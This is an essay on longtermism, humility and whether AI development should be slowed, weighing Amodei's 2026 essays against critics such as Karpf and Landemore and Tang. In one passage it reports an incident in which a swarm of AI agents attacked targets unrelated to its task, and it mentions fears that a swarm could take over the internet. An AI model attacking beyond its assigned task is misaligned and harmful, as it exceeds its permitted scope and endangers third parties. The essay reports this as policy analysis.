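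The philosopher Rupert Read and a co-author want people to be much humbler about systems they do not understand. In *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a review of MacAskill's book, they accuse him of wanting to manage the risks of AGI without considering the option of not building it. They would rather impose moratoriums, citing the treaties that banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. The precedent is mixed. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty, so a moratorium on AI would need far better inspection.

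Read and his co-author agree with MacAskill that people today treat future generations badly, but they fear that longtermists would reverse the injustice. They quote the political scientist Joseph Nye, who warned that a crude utilitarian calculation would create "a dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Since future people cannot dictate anything themselves, the danger is that living people would claim to speak for them, and nobody could check whether those people had understood future generations correctly.

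Even people with good intentions may do more harm than good. MacAskill is optimistic about the future partly because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept this but reply that harm is easier to do than good. On any day, a driver could kill or injure many people by ploughing into a crowd, but could not save as many. Bodies, ecosystems and societies depend on many parts working together, so damage to one part can disable the whole. Accidents and side effects are therefore more likely to make things worse than better, especially when they involve advanced technology and huge numbers of people.

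It is an overstatement to say that no invention has been able to do as much good as weapons of mass destruction could do harm. Vaccines wiped out smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the 20th century alone. But eradication came nearly two centuries after the first vaccine, and a nuclear war could kill as many people within days. This difference in speed is a good reason to be careful about building AI, and also about drastic schemes to control it.

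Persson and Savulescu's own remedy is more presumptuous than most of what longtermists propose. They think people care too much about themselves and those close to them to protect the distant future, so protecting it will require moral enhancement, including by biological means. Somebody would have to decide which human motives to change, and that would take far more authority than funding AI safety research does.

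### What longtermists can answer

Most longtermists say they want to stop anyone, including themselves, from imposing a final vision of the future. They try to prevent extinction and lock-in so that later generations can decide what to do. MacAskill and Ord both favour a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would debate what a good future is before doing anything irreversible.

Keeping options open is less neutral than it sounds. MacAskill himself describes a "lock-in paradox", in which society has to make some institutions permanent to prevent a more complete lock-in. For example, it might have to protect free debate from people who would abolish it. Persson and Savulescu add that a tolerant society may let intolerant movements grow until they win. Someone therefore has to enforce openness, and later generations need a way to remove whoever does so. Building AGI also closes an option,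 because people could probably never return to a world in which nobody knew how to build it.

Longtermists also allow that their moral views may be wrong. MacAskill warns that if people today are mistaken enough, even their best-intended efforts could be doing harm. Someone who takes this seriously should be very reluctant to lie, steal or use violence for the sake of the future. Nearly every moral tradition condemns these acts in most circumstances, and if a calculation favors one of them, an error is more likely than a real exception.

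Another answer is that inaction is also a choice. If a few companies are building dangerous AI, people who keep quiet out of modesty leave the decision to those companies. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks humility requires silence, but it does not give the people who speak up any special authority. Someone who sees a fire should shout a warning and call the fire brigade, but would need a much better justification to demolish a neighbour's house in case the fire spread.

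Carlsmith imagines people in the very distant future, living in a flourishing civilisation spread across the universe, looking back at the 21st century. They can see that irresponsible people could have prevented that civilisation from ever existing. The ten billion or so humans of the time "held the whole thing in their hands. And they barely noticed." Carlsmith hopes these descendants would feel a connection with people who had thought about them, like the one he feels with Walt Whitman, who addressed poems to readers a century ahead. His essay is for readers who accept his picture of the stakes but still feel indifferent, and he describes it as a mix of thought experiment and fantasy.

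He admits that the descendants would also see longtermists' mistakes. Much or even all of the effort might be wasted on plans that could never have worked or catastrophes that were never going to happen. Some of it might have been "just a game, something social, fanciful, self-serving". Wasted effort can still have been sensible, just as a fire extinguisher can be worth buying even if the house never burns. Self-serving effort is worse, because people may continue it after the evidence has turned against it.

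The thought experiment is a better answer to indifference than to the charge of presumption. MacAskill imagines a dictatorship whose citizens sincerely support it, and they would feel just as grateful to its founders. Approval from people whose values you have shaped is weak evidence that you chose well, and imagined approval is weaker still. The descendants also could not consent on behalf of anyone their benefactors had harmed.

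### AI developers on both sides of the argument

AI developers cite high stakes as a reason both to build AI and to slow it down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He argues that if careful companies refused to build AI, people would lose these benefits or authoritarian governments would get the technology first.

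In the same essay, published in September, Amodei calls on companies to improve their models more slowly. He says he changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to its task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

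Believing that the stakes are high isn't enough to decide whether to build AI, slow down or stop, because the choice also depends on what people would do with more time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Delay would also lead to deaths if he is right about medicine. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI could save a third of them, so a year's delay would mean 20 million more deaths. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at one in ten could easily believe that a year of careful work would achieve this. But if the total risk is one in 1,000, even eliminating it would not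 be enough, and Singer's advice to help people now would favour speed.

Anthropic also has to justify its own part in the race. In a sequel from November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that he and his co-founders expected to make AI less risky than it would be without them. They thought other companies would adopt their safety methods and compete to attract people who cared about safety, which he calls a "race to the top". He acknowledges that this works better if Anthropic leads the field, but that its lead also speeds up the field.

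Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 10% without Anthropic, and the company's good example reduces it to 8%. If Anthropic also speeds up the race, it has still made the world safer if the added risk is one percentage point, but not if it is three. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but he is judging his own company, and a founder would find it very hard to conclude that the world would be better off had it never existed.

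Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing essays by technology executives, thinks Amodei is sincere but puts commercial ambition first. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he writes, "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Anthropic went public two months later. Karpf also says that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could abandon them whenever they interfered with its plans.

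The first proposal is that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them. Evaluators at Anthropic might get their salaries from people with money in the company, or earn so much less than the staff around them that they would soon apply for jobs there.

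Karpf exaggerates when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had already asked governments to make other leading companies accept evaluators, and in November he proposed laws to require audits and limit the speed of development. But a speed limit could hold Anthropic back or protect its lead, so his support for one does not show that he would accept a rule that mainly hurt his own company.

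The biographer Walter Isaacson finds that many developers feel trapped in a race none of them can pause, and that many see humility as a handicap, according to the notes to EconTalk's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. But Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that agreement among chief executives will not end the race, because each company and each government fears that others will continue.

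Hélène Landemore, a political scientist, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, compare the choice between slowing down and racing to a stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Suppose that slowing down together is worth 3 to each company, racing is worth 1, and slowing down while anyone else races is worth nothing. A company with one rival should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. With four rivals, each independently 75% likely to slow down, the chance that all of them will is only 32%, so the company should race, even though every company would prefer a shared slowdown.

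The solution is for each company to have good evidence that the others are keeping their word. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators chosen by the companies could provide that evidence, particularly to a rival government. They want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. It would give people outside the industry a say in how much risk to accept, a decision Amodei's plan leaves mostly to companies and governments.

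This solution works only if companies prefer a shared slowdown to winning. A company that expects the winner to control the long-run future might value winning at 5 instead of 1. It would then race even if it were certain that everyone else had slowed down, and only enforcement could stop it. The more firmly developers believe that AI will give someone decisive power, the less they can rely on trusting each other to slow down.

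An assembly might also be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. AI needed only four years to take over most of the programming at the companies that develop it. But if institutions are too slow for AI, that is as much a reason to slow AI down as to bypass the institutions.

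Some people inside the companies already want to go further than Amodei. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills (2026) that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety. Anonymous sources cannot show how common these views are, but the people who hold them know much more about the unreleased models than outsiders do.

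One proposal under debate is to keep the strongest models for use inside the companies that build them. That would prevent outsiders from misusing the models, but it would also give a few companies sole control of the most powerful AI. If AI can give a small group lasting power, this is one of the most likely ways. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

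In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. As he states it, the promise leaves that judgment to Anthropic, although stopping could cost its shareholders a fortune. The promise would be more credible if the company announced in advance what evidence would make it stop, and let people with no stake in its success decide whether that evidence had appeared.
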